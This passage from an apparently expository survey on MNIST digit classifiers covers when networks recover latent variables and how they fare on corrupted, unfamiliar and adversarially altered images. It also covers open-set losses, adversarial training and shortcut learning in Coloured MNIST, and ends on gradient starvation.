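The theorem covers all four rows, so the lower figures show how far training can fall short of the ideal. The figure was still 97.5% with only ten classes and five latent variables. It was 99.6% when the latent variables followed a normal distribution, which the theorem doesn't cover, but 85.4% when they followed a Laplace distribution.

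They also used collections of rendered pictures in which each object's position and size are known. On Shapes 3D, they trained a network only to predict the object's category. Size estimates from a linear readout of its representation had a correlation of 0.99 with the true sizes, compared with 0.21 for a readout from the pixels. On photographs of real objects, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from the pixels.

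These results support the theorem less directly than they seem to. They compare the network with raw pixels, and the probes on random digit networks showed that an untrained network would have been a harder baseline. Also, when a collection combines every category with every position, knowing the position reveals nothing about the category. The differences v_a − v_b then have no component in the direction of position, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to recover it. Something else must have kept the position readable, perhaps just that the training objective didn't reward removing it.

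Reizinger and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones on ImageNet photographs. Linear readouts from the trained networks did better than chance at predicting most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as an unusual shape or texture. Some properties, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, could also be predicted from untrained networks or from the pixels.

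### Nine directions for ten digits

The theorem assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables, but the digit network has 128 hidden units. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) extends the argument to layers of any width. It also distinguishes two causal orders. For MNIST, the label causes the latent variables, because a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. For a photograph that an annotator labels afterwards, the latent variables cause the label.

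The order affects what a classifier can recover. When labels cause latent variables, Zhou and Klindt assume that every latent variable matters for the classification, and their model then needs more classes than latent variables. When latent variables cause labels, the label may depend on only a few combinations of them, and the network has no need to recover the rest. Both cases share the assumption that the probabilities have the form

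P(y | z) = softmax(W*z),

where W* is a table with one row for each class. Adding the same vector to every row changes no probability, so one can subtract the average row first. The rank of the resulting table, written n′, is the number of independent combinations of latent variables that affect the label.

If the last layer has at least n′ units, every solution with the lowest expected loss has the form

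h(z) = Az + ν(z).

The part Az is linear in the latent variables and contains everything that affects the network's probabilities. The part ν(z) lies in directions that have no effect on the output. It can be any function of z, including zero or a highly nonlinear function.

If the layer has fewer than n′ units, the best solution is generally nonlinear. A linear layer this narrow must map a whole range of latent vectors to zero activation, so the network predicts equal probabilities for all of them, although the true probabilities vary. Zhou and Klindt show that such a layer could be optimal only if all the output weight vectors were the same, which would make the network predict equal probabilities for every image. Some other linear layer would always achieve a lower loss than that. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear networks reached a lower loss than linear ones when the layer had 2,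 4 or 6 units. With 8 or 10 units, both came close to the lowest possible loss.

For digits, W* has ten rows that add up to zero after centring, so its rank is at most nine. The theorem therefore fixes at most nine directions of the 128-dimensional representation. The other directions, at least 119 of them, don't affect any of the ten probabilities. If people vary their handwriting in more than nine independent ways, which seems likely, a digit classifier can't recover all of them through its output layer. A factor that is equally common in every digit, as slant might roughly be, doesn't count towards the nine.

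ReLU units give a simple example of the unconstrained part. A single unit can't represent a latent variable z that takes both signs, because its activation can't go below zero. Two units together can, with activations max(0, z) and max(0, −z). If their output weights are u and −u, their joint contribution to a logit is uz, as the theorem requires. The sum of the two activations is |z|, which isn't linear in z, but it lies in a direction that doesn't affect the logits.

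Zhou and Klindt also prove that each unit matches one latent variable under much stricter conditions, including a preference for small activations and exactly as many units as latent variables. The digit network's layer has 128 units for at most nine directions, which is far from meeting the condition on the number of units, so its smudged weight pictures don't conflict with the theory.

### Where the assumptions strain

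The proof requires only that the network's probabilities match the true ones, which any strictly proper loss would achieve, and that the true log-odds are linear in the latent variables. Without the linearity assumption, the theorem would show only that the network has learned the log-odds between digits.

Real handwriting could easily break it. Suppose one latent variable z follows a normal distribution within each digit, with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1 for 4s, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 for 9s. The log-odds of a 9 over a 4 are then

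(3z² + 10z + 3)/8 − ln 2.

The squared term appears because 9s vary more than 4s. These log-odds are the same at z = −1 and z = −7/3, so the part of the representation that affects the choice between 4 and 9 doesn't distinguish the two values. The network would have learned exactly what it needs to classify the digits without recovering z.

The theorem also assumes a global minimum of the expected loss, with unlimited data and a free choice of any continuous function. The digit network has a finite training set and may be unable to compute the ideal function. Minimizing its training loss also leads towards neural collapse, which draws all the training 4s towards a single point, whereas the theorem requires 4s with different latent variables to stay apart. A network that has nearly collapsed on its training images therefore can't have recovered their latent variables in the way the theorem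 describes.

Near-certain labels cause a further problem, because errors in very large log-odds barely change the loss. If the true probability of a 4 is 0.9999 and the network gives 0.999, its log-odds are too low by 2.3, a quarter of their true value, but the expected loss rises by only 0.00067. The same error of 2.3 on an image with a true probability of 0.5 raises it by 0.55, about 800 times as much. Most MNIST digits are perfectly legible, so training puts little pressure on the network to get their log-odds right. The likely result can be seen in the artificial data, where raising κ from 10 to 50, which makes classes tighter and labels more certain, cut the share of variation explained from 99.8% to 65.5%. Reizinger and colleagues suggest a related cause, which is that the examples crowd around the class centres and leave the space between them poorly covered.

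The expected loss and the equation for h(z) both cover only images that the data source can produce, so neither theorem restricts what the network does with other images, such as a photograph of a shoe.

The assumption that all classes are equally common is less serious. Zhou and Klindt point out that unequal frequencies only add a constant to each logit, and the biases in the digit network's output layer can absorb those constants.

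### Whether different networks learn the same thing

If two networks both recovered the same latent variables up to a linear map, a linear map would also connect the two networks. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a version of this in 2020, as Reizinger and colleagues recount, and their proof needs no assumption about latent variables. Two networks that both predict the true probabilities must agree on every difference between logits. For digits, this forces them to agree on up to nine weighted sums of their activations. Because this agreement follows from predicting the same probabilities, it is weak evidence on its own that both networks have found the real factors behind handwriting.

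In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the much broader claim that networks with different designs, training data and tasks are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced the data. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that identifiability might explain such convergence. The proof would support this only for networks whose tasks depend on the same latent variables in a log-linear way.

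Zhou and Klindt tested a related prediction: if a unit has isolated one latent variable, a similar unit should exist in other networks. They scored each unit by how selectively it responded, then looked for the most closely correlated unit in another network. In all twelve comparisons among four vision networks, more selective units had closer matches. Language models showed the same pattern more weakly. Recordings from two macaques gave correlations of 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant, so the evidence from brains is suggestive at best.

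Networks trained on the same data with the same loss do not always converge on the same representation. Among the networks trained on merged classes, ResNet kept airplanes apart from dogs and VGG did not. The labels did not depend on that distinction, so the loss did not constrain whether the networks learned it. Networks seem most likely to converge on distinctions their tasks require, and it is harder to show that they also converge on others.

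### Right answers from a fractured network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to develop further. Others learned by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently inside. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the mouth of a skull, while similar changes in the networks trained by gradient descent tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

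They call the second kind of structure fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what should be one concept, and entangled because a single piece affects several unrelated things. They propose that large networks may have the same problem. This remains a hypothesis for digit networks, because a network that draws one picture is very different from a classifier that has to handle thousands of new images. But the picture-drawing network does show that correct outputs don't guarantee a well-organised internal structure.

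The identifiability theorems don't rule this out, even where their assumptions hold. They describe the last-layer representation as a function of the latent variables but place no condition on how the earlier layers compute it. A deep digit network could detect crossed and uncrossed 7s with two unrelated sets of units and combine the results just before the last layer. It would reach the same loss as a network with one shared detector, but further training on uncrossed 7s alone might improve one set of units and leave the other unchanged.

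## Testing the digit concept on unfamiliar and hostile images

The theorems about recovering latent variables don't cover smudged scans, house numbers or letters of the alphabet, so only experiments can show how a digit network responds to them. A network can handle one kind of change well and another badly.

### New digits from the same source

The mildest change is a new sample of the same kind of handwriting. LeNet-5 did slightly worse on the reconstructed test digits than on the standard ones, and Yadav and Bottou found the same for other classifiers. A network with one hidden layer of 800 units, the one most similar to the small digit network, misclassified 1.61% of the standard test images and 2.02% of the reconstructed ones. For ResNet-18 the figures were 0.41% and 0.51%.

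One possible reason is that researchers had spent 25 years choosing designs that did well on the same 10,000 public images. If this had badly distorted the results, some networks with excellent public scores should have lost their lead on the new digits, but the ranking hardly changed. Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to paired comparisons. Two networks tested on the same images face the same hard cases, so even a small difference between them is informative. If one network misclassifies four images that the other gets right, and the reverse never happens, the first can be called worse with 95% confidence. That difference is only 0.04 percentage points, while an error rate near 1% is itself uncertain by about 0.2 points. They conclude that a change in the kind of data is a much greater danger than an overused test set.

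### Damaged digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, damaged the MNIST test images in 15 ways that leave the digit readable, such as adding noise, fog or zigzag lines. They trained a convolutional network on clean digits only. Its accuracy was 99.22% on clean test images and averaged 90.7% over the 15 damaged versions, so its error rate was about 12 times as high. The average hides large differences:

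| Change to the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.22% |
| Shot noise (random speckle) | 98.26% |
| Brighter image | 97.32% |
| Rotation | 93.73% |
| Fog | 91.68% |
| Outlines only | 67.17% |
| Digit moved off centre | 56.33% |

The last two rows account for more than half of all the errors on damaged images. A person hardly notices that a digit has moved, but every digit in MNIST is centred, so training never required the network to recognise digits anywhere else. A convolutional network's shared filters help only partly, because its later layers usually have separate weights for each position, so a shifted digit reaches weights that training adjusted for other parts of a digit.

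These figures shouldn't be taken as typical of real scans, because Mu and Gilmer chose the corruptions and their strengths partly because they caused networks to fail. They judged by eye that the digits were still readable and didn't measure how accurately people read them.

When they continued training the network on one kind of damage, its accuracy on that kind rose to about 99%. They then trained it on 30 kinds of damage and tested it on a 31st, leaving out each kind in turn. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar kind rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Some kinds improved a lot. Accuracy on off-centre digits went from 56% to 87%, perhaps because the other 30 kinds included rotation and rescaling. Others got worse, and accuracy on images with an inverted stripe fell from 91% to 75%. A person who had learned to read digits through 30 kinds of damage would presumably cope with one more, but the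 network seems to have learned mostly about the particular kinds it trained on.

### Digits from another source

Photographs of house numbers differ from MNIST images in many more ways at once. The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset contains small colour photographs of digits in many typefaces, on textured backgrounds and often next to other digits. To test the small digit network on them, an engineer would first have to convert them to 28 by 28 greyscale images. Even then, a photograph may show dark digits on a light wall, whereas MNIST digits are bright on a black background, which has a pixel value of zero.

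This reversal alone would upset the network. If a hidden unit's weighted sum for an image x is w · x + b, its sum for the negative of that image, in which each pixel value becomes 1 minus the old one, is

w · (1 − x) + b = (Σ w_i + b) − w · x.

Whatever made the unit more active in the original now makes it less active. The output weights were fitted to the original activations, so the resulting logits may have little to do with the digit.

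Accuracy may be low in such a case because the hidden layer has lost the information about which digit the image shows, or because it carries that information in a form the old output weights can't use. An engineer can tell these causes apart by freezing the hidden layer, retraining only the output weights on labelled house numbers, and testing on new ones. If accuracy recovers, the problem was in the old output weights. Mu and Gilmer's retraining doesn't separate the two causes, because it continued to adjust the whole network.

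A retrained output layer might do fairly well on house numbers even if training on MNIST had contributed nothing, since linear probes on an untrained convolutional network got only 2% of MNIST digits wrong. A fair test would compare any recovery in accuracy with the result of the same procedure on a network whose hidden weights are random.

The student network that never saw a 3 clearly had a faulty output layer, because adjusting one output bias removed most of its errors on 3s. But only the mix of digits differed between training and testing, and the handwriting was the same, so this result doesn't show that a representation of handwriting would still work on photographs.

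### Images that are not digits

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so a digit network can signal that an image is not a digit only by spreading its probability over all ten answers. During training on digits, that lowers the loss only for the occasional ambiguous handwritten digit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested digit classifiers on pure noise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They generated 10,000 images by drawing each of the 784 pixel values at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A maxout network, a relative of the ReLU network, gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. It labelled 45.3% of them as 5s and none as 8s.

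Part of the explanation is scale. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by three multiplies every logit by three, which makes the network more confident even though the pattern in the image is the same. The noise images have a length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) of about √784 = 28, while a typical MNIST digit has a length of roughly 9. The noise images are therefore far outside the range of the training data, where a nearly linear function gives extreme values.

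The test is somewhat artificial because about two thirds of the noise values are below 0 or above 1, so no scanner could produce these images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on such noise reduced the network's error on it to zero without harming its accuracy on digits. But altering the noise images with a single small step, designed to raise the probability of a digit, was enough to make the network confidently mistake them for digits again.

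Letters are a more realistic test. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes a convolutional network that was trained on MNIST and then shown characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network gave most of them a high probability of being some digit. The usual defence is to reject any image whose top probability falls below a threshold, but a threshold high enough to exclude the Devanagari characters also excluded most real digits.

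Dhamija and colleagues' reply was to train on examples of non-digits, using handwritten letters. For digits the loss stays as it was. For a letter it becomes

loss = −(1/10) Σ ln q_k, summing over the ten digits.

This is cross-entropy with a target of 0.1 for every digit, so the earlier proof about true probabilities applies: the loss is lowest when the network gives each digit a probability of exactly 0.1. They call it the Entropic Open-Set loss. A second version, the Objectosphere loss, also acts directly on the last-layer representation h. It adds

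λ · max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)² for a digit, and λ‖h‖² for a non-digit,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ξ is a minimum length for the representations of digits. If the output layer has no biases, a representation of length zero makes all ten logits zero and all ten probabilities equal. The idea came from an observation about ordinary training, which already gave unknown characters shorter representations than digits, with average lengths of 32 and 95. The new loss widens a gap that was already there.

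Dhamija and colleagues compared the methods by setting each network's threshold so that it accepted the same small share of non-digits. The table shows the share of MNIST test digits that each network accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the non-digits. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

| Training | Devanagari | NotMNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
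| Digits only | 7.8% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| Letters as an eleventh class | 75.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 95.8% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |

Even the network trained only on digits easily rejected the photographs. The characters most like digits caused the most trouble, so the choice of training examples mattered. Training on letters also taught the network to reject photographs, but training on photographs didn't teach it to reject letters. An engineer who adds this loss still has to guess which non-digits the network will be given, because the new term, like the old one, covers a finite list of images.

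The figures also come from a network with only two units in its last hidden layer, which Dhamija and colleagues chose so they could plot the representation. The gains were much smaller with a larger network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had to reject house numbers. At the same 1% rate, it correctly accepted 46.0% of the photographs with ordinary training, 42.8% with the Entropic Open-Set loss and 50.7% with the Objectosphere loss.

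### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to such inputs largely because they behave too linearly, whereas the first explanations had blamed overfitting or the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Their argument starts with a weighted sum of pixels.

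Suppose a classifier has to choose between 7 and 1, and its score in favour of 7 is w · x. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then takes ε|w_i| off the score. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the total is

change in score = ε · m · n.

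If each of 784 pixels has a weight of size 0.05 and changes by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the score is the log-odds of a 7 and starts at 3, the probability of a 7 falls from 0.953 to 0.285. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score would be 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, or 28 times smaller. So a network can barely respond to random noise and still fail under a deliberately chosen change that is no larger on any pixel.

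A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that units such as ReLUs make it behave much like one near any given image. They therefore computed the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which the Calvin University notebook also used to change its network's answer. With ε = 0.25, it produced an error rate on MNIST of 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read these images easily, because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or background and a change of 0.25 doesn't turn one into the other.

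The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer: an image designed to fool one network often fools another. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weighted sums, the same change to an image disrupts them all. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both got an adversarial image wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is too simple as it stands. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines leading away from an image and found more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That seems right if the assumption is that the network is linear between an image and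 its adversarial version. But a function can change slope often and still fall steadily, so the result doesn't rule out that small changes to the image add up.

### Features that people cannot see

The sum explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training would produce weights that respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such weights respond to patterns that do predict the label.

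"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

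A feature can be both useful and fragile. Suppose that 700 pixels have an average brightness of 0.10 in 4s and 0.12 in 9s, and that each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference is too small to see on one pixel, but the pixels' total brightness averages 70 for 4s and 84 for 9s, with a standard deviation of only about 2.6. A classifier that puts its boundary at 77 is therefore right about 99.6% of the time. An attacker who darkens each of these pixels by 0.02 lowers the total for an average 9 to that of an average 4. Cross-entropy does not discourage the network from using this feature, which lowers the loss on the training images just as effectively as the shape of the digit does.

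To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of pictures that look mislabelled. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph, say of a dog, and changed it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and trained a new network from scratch on nothing but images of this kind. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful about real cats. These are the accuracies on ordinary, unaltered test photographs:

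| Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with true labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random class and labelled as that class | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the true one and labelled as that class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The last row is more striking because every dog in that training set had the same wrong label. A network that relied on features people can see would have learned to give dogs that label, and its accuracy on real photographs would have been close to zero.

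In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a network already trained to resist attacks to remove non-robust features from the training images, as far as they could. They rebuilt each image to match the original only in the properties that network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the data, not only on the loss or the network.

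Critics accept most of these results but dispute how much they explain. One objection is that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes the sum of a robust feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues grant this, but reply that a network trained only on such fragile parts could not have classified real photographs. Another objection is that the altered images might leak some robust information about their new labels. Goh measured this leak and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy when the new labels were random. The leak can't easily explain the result in the last row of the table, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

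A more serious limitation is that some adversarial examples work without any such features. Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and that a new network can't learn anything from, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. The two kinds can coexist, so Ilyas and colleagues' title claims more than their experiments show.

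Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than patterns foreign to human vision. For digits, the equivalent might be a few pixels where the top of a 4 closes into a 9. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test of usefulness. If these features were as good as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that they fall short of this. The main experiments used photographs, so they don't show how much of an MNIST network's weakness comes from useful features and how much from blind spots.

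### Training on the worst nearby image

If an ordinary loss leaves the network free to use fragile features, one remedy is to compute the loss on images in which an attacker has already spoiled them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

minimise over the weights: average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any change that moves each pixel by at most ε. L can still be cross-entropy. The formula for scoring an answer is the same as before, and only the images on which the network earns its score are different.

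For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked out. The worst change lowers the score s in favour of the correct class by ε Σ|w_i|, so the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−(s − ε Σ|w_i|))).

With the numbers from the earlier calculation, a score of 3 gives an ordinary loss of 0.049 and an adversarial loss of 1.255. The formula also shows why minimizing the adversarial loss discourages the use of fragile features. In the invented example, each of the 700 pixels differs from the boundary value by 0.01 on average, so giving a pixel a weight of size w adds 0.01w to the average score. The attacker can subtract εw. If ε is above 0.01, the attacker subtracts more than the weight adds, and if the pixels carry no other information, the best weight is zero. A stroke that changes a pixel from 0 to 1 is still worth using.

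A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst image with projected gradient descent. For each MNIST training image, they started from a random point within ε = 0.3 of it on every pixel, then took 40 steps of 0.01 that raised the loss, returning any pixel that passed the limit to the limit. They then adjusted the weights by ordinary backpropagation to lower the loss on the resulting image. The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst image, but 100,000 random starts around the same digit ended at very similar losses, which suggests that much worse images are hard to find by following gradients.

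An ordinarily trained convolutional network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack with ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained network did far better:

| Test images for the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% |
| Single-step attack | 95.6% |
| 40-step attack | 93.2% |
| 100-step attack, best of 20 starts | 89.3% |

Training against a weak attack isn't enough to make a network robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single-step attacks and cut their network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained this way adapt to the narrow set of images that the single step produces and don't resist a longer search at all. The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when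 trained against the longer search, they gave the same answer to every image.

### What this training achieved on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argued that the network had not learned something closer to the shape of a digit, although the 89.3% looks like strong evidence that it had. They pointed out that rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image, which requires no knowledge of digits, does almost as well. With changes limited to 0.3, a background pixel can rise only from 0 to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, and a pixel of full ink can fall only to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. The attacker can flip only the few pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8.

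Results on Mu and Gilmer's corrupted images independently support this explanation. Brightening the whole image pushes the background towards the rounding threshold. The ordinary network still classified 97.3% of the brightened digits correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 10.4% and 44.6% correctly. Over the whole benchmark, those three networks made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

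Schott and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' network with limits on the total squared change or the number of altered pixels, rather than on the change to each pixel. Under those limits, the smallest successful changes were about as small as for an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues had reported considerable resistance to attacks with a limited total squared change, probably because they searched by following gradients. A network that has learned something like rounding has gradients near zero almost everywhere, which leaves such a search with no direction to follow. Schott and colleagues included attacks that use only the network's answers and so don't depend on gradients.

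The network also classified unrecognisable images as digits with high confidence, and the image changes that caused it to misclassify digits made little sense to people. Both findings suggest that it lacked a human-like concept of a digit. If it had classified digits by shape, the smallest change that switched its answer from 4 to 9 should have made the image look more like a 9.

Their own classifier comes nearer to this. It has a separate generative model for each digit, trained to produce images of that digit, and it chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Most of the altered images it misclassified did look like something between two digits. But resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary damage. On MNIST-C, the classifier averaged 82.5%, below the ordinary network's 91.2% (both averages include the clean images), and it got only 24.4% right when a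 stripe of the image was inverted.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training on noisy images clearly improved accuracy on MNIST-C, while adversarial training severely reduced it. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise as large as the attack, their network still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits. A possible reason, based on the earlier sum, is that random changes mostly cancel and so rarely resemble the change an attacker would choose.

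Researchers still use MNIST for these tests. *RECAP* (2026) proposes a new kind of classifier, trains it only on clean digits and tests it on 75 corrupted versions of the test set, made by applying 15 corruptions at five strengths each. It calls this collection MNIST-C, the same name Mu and Gilmer used for theirs, but adapts the corruptions from a benchmark for photographs, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

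For a network trained with cross-entropy on clean MNIST digits and nothing else, the answers depend on which meaning of "robust" one has in mind:

| Meaning of "robust" | Evidence | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads new digits from the same source | Error of 2.02%, against 1.61% on the standard test | Yes |
| Copes with moderate noise, blur or rotation | 91% to 98% accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions | Mostly |
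| Copes with digits moved off centre or reduced to outlines | 56% and 67% accuracy | No |
| Reads digits from a very different source, such as house numbers | Reversed contrast alone disrupts the hidden units | Doubtful without retraining |
| Gives low confidence to images that are not digits | A threshold that admits 1% of Devanagari characters keeps 7.8% of digits | No |
| Withstands small deliberate changes | 6.4% accuracy after a single-step attack | No |

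## Finding and correcting a classifier that learned the wrong feature

A network that fails when conditions change may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the one its designers intended it to learn. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital. MNIST's uniform images offer few such shortcuts, so researchers add them on purpose.

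### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned MNIST into a two-class problem called Coloured MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Next, they coloured each digit red or green, with one colour for each label. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% of the test images.

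A classifier that uses only shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, in training or in testing. One that uses only colour is right on 85% of the pooled training images. The lowest expected loss for each is the entropy of the label given the feature it uses:

shape: −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562

colour: −0.85 ln 0.85 − 0.15 ln 0.15 = 0.423.

The same arithmetic gives the figures for a classifier that uses both features as well as possible, and for all three on the test set:

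| Features used | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 75% | 0.562 | 75% |
| Colour | 0.423 | 85% | 1.724 | 10% |
| Both | 0.354 | 85% | 1.381 | 10% |

The classifier that uses both features adds their log-odds. Colour contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and shape contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so the classifier follows colour whenever the two disagree. Using shape as well lowers the loss by making the probabilities more accurate, but the classifier gives the same answers as it would using colour alone.

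Arjovsky and colleagues used ordinary training to produce a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing. The training accuracy is above the 85% achievable from colour alone, so the network must also have memorised some individual images. A network trained with the same loss on greyscale copies of the same digits reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing.

A small change in the training data would have reversed the outcome. If colour had matched the label in 70% of the training images, it would have contributed log-odds of only 0.85, and the best classifier would have followed shape when the two cues conflicted. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut in a simplified simulation of this task, where the test data reverse the correlation. As the match between colour and label rose to 98% in training,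 test accuracy fell to 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85%.

### When both features predict perfectly

In Coloured MNIST, relying on colour gives a lower loss than relying on shape, so the loss favours the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines a case where the loss favours neither feature. Each image has an MNIST digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph underneath. A 0 always appears above a car and a 1 above a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. The photographs are harder to classify, but a standard network trained on them alone still classified 95.4% correctly.

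Four kinds of convolutional network reached 100% accuracy on the combined images. To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. When they randomised the digits, the networks' scores became unrelated to the label. When they randomised the photographs, the scores hardly changed, so the networks were about as confident about a 0 above a truck as about a 0 above a car. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with all ten digits paired with all ten kinds of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digit.

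A classifier can rely on an easy feature even when harder ones predict the label better. In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, the easy feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several harder ones allowed 100%. The easy feature needed only a single straight boundary to separate the classes, while the harder ones needed a boundary with six pieces. Small networks learned the harder features perfectly when the easy one was missing. When it was present, they ignored all the others and got about 95% of the test examples right. Using the harder features would have given a lower loss, so the networks relied on the easy one because of the training process, not because doing so minimized the loss.

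### How an easy feature starves a hard one

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why a classifier learns one feature and neglects another. Images with small errors contribute little to the gradient, so once one feature has made the errors small, little gradient remains for learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the idea into a theory for networks trained with cross-entropy.

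A linear classifier with two features shows the effect. Suppose both features always point to the correct class, but one has a strength of 3 and the other a strength of 1. The score for the correct class is s = 3u + v, where the weights u and v start at zero. Gradient descent changes them at the rates

du/dt = 3(1 − q) and dv/dt = 1 − q,

where q is the probability of the correct class. The strong feature's contribution, 3u, therefore grows nine times as fast as the weak one's. When the score reaches 5, the strong feature accounts for 4.5 of it and the weak one for 0.5. By then the error 1 − q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so learning has slowed about 75-fold. With the weak feature alone, training would have continued until that feature supplied the whole score.

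Suppose the strong feature points to the wrong class in a test image. The score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.018, even though it has learned something about the weak feature. In training, one such image would have an error of 0.982, as much as 147 ordinary images combined. If 1% of the training images were like this, they would contribute more to the gradient than the other 99%, and the weak feature's weight would keep growing.

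Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs under simplifying assumptions, including a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. They also showed that a small change in the data can cause it. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking groups of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

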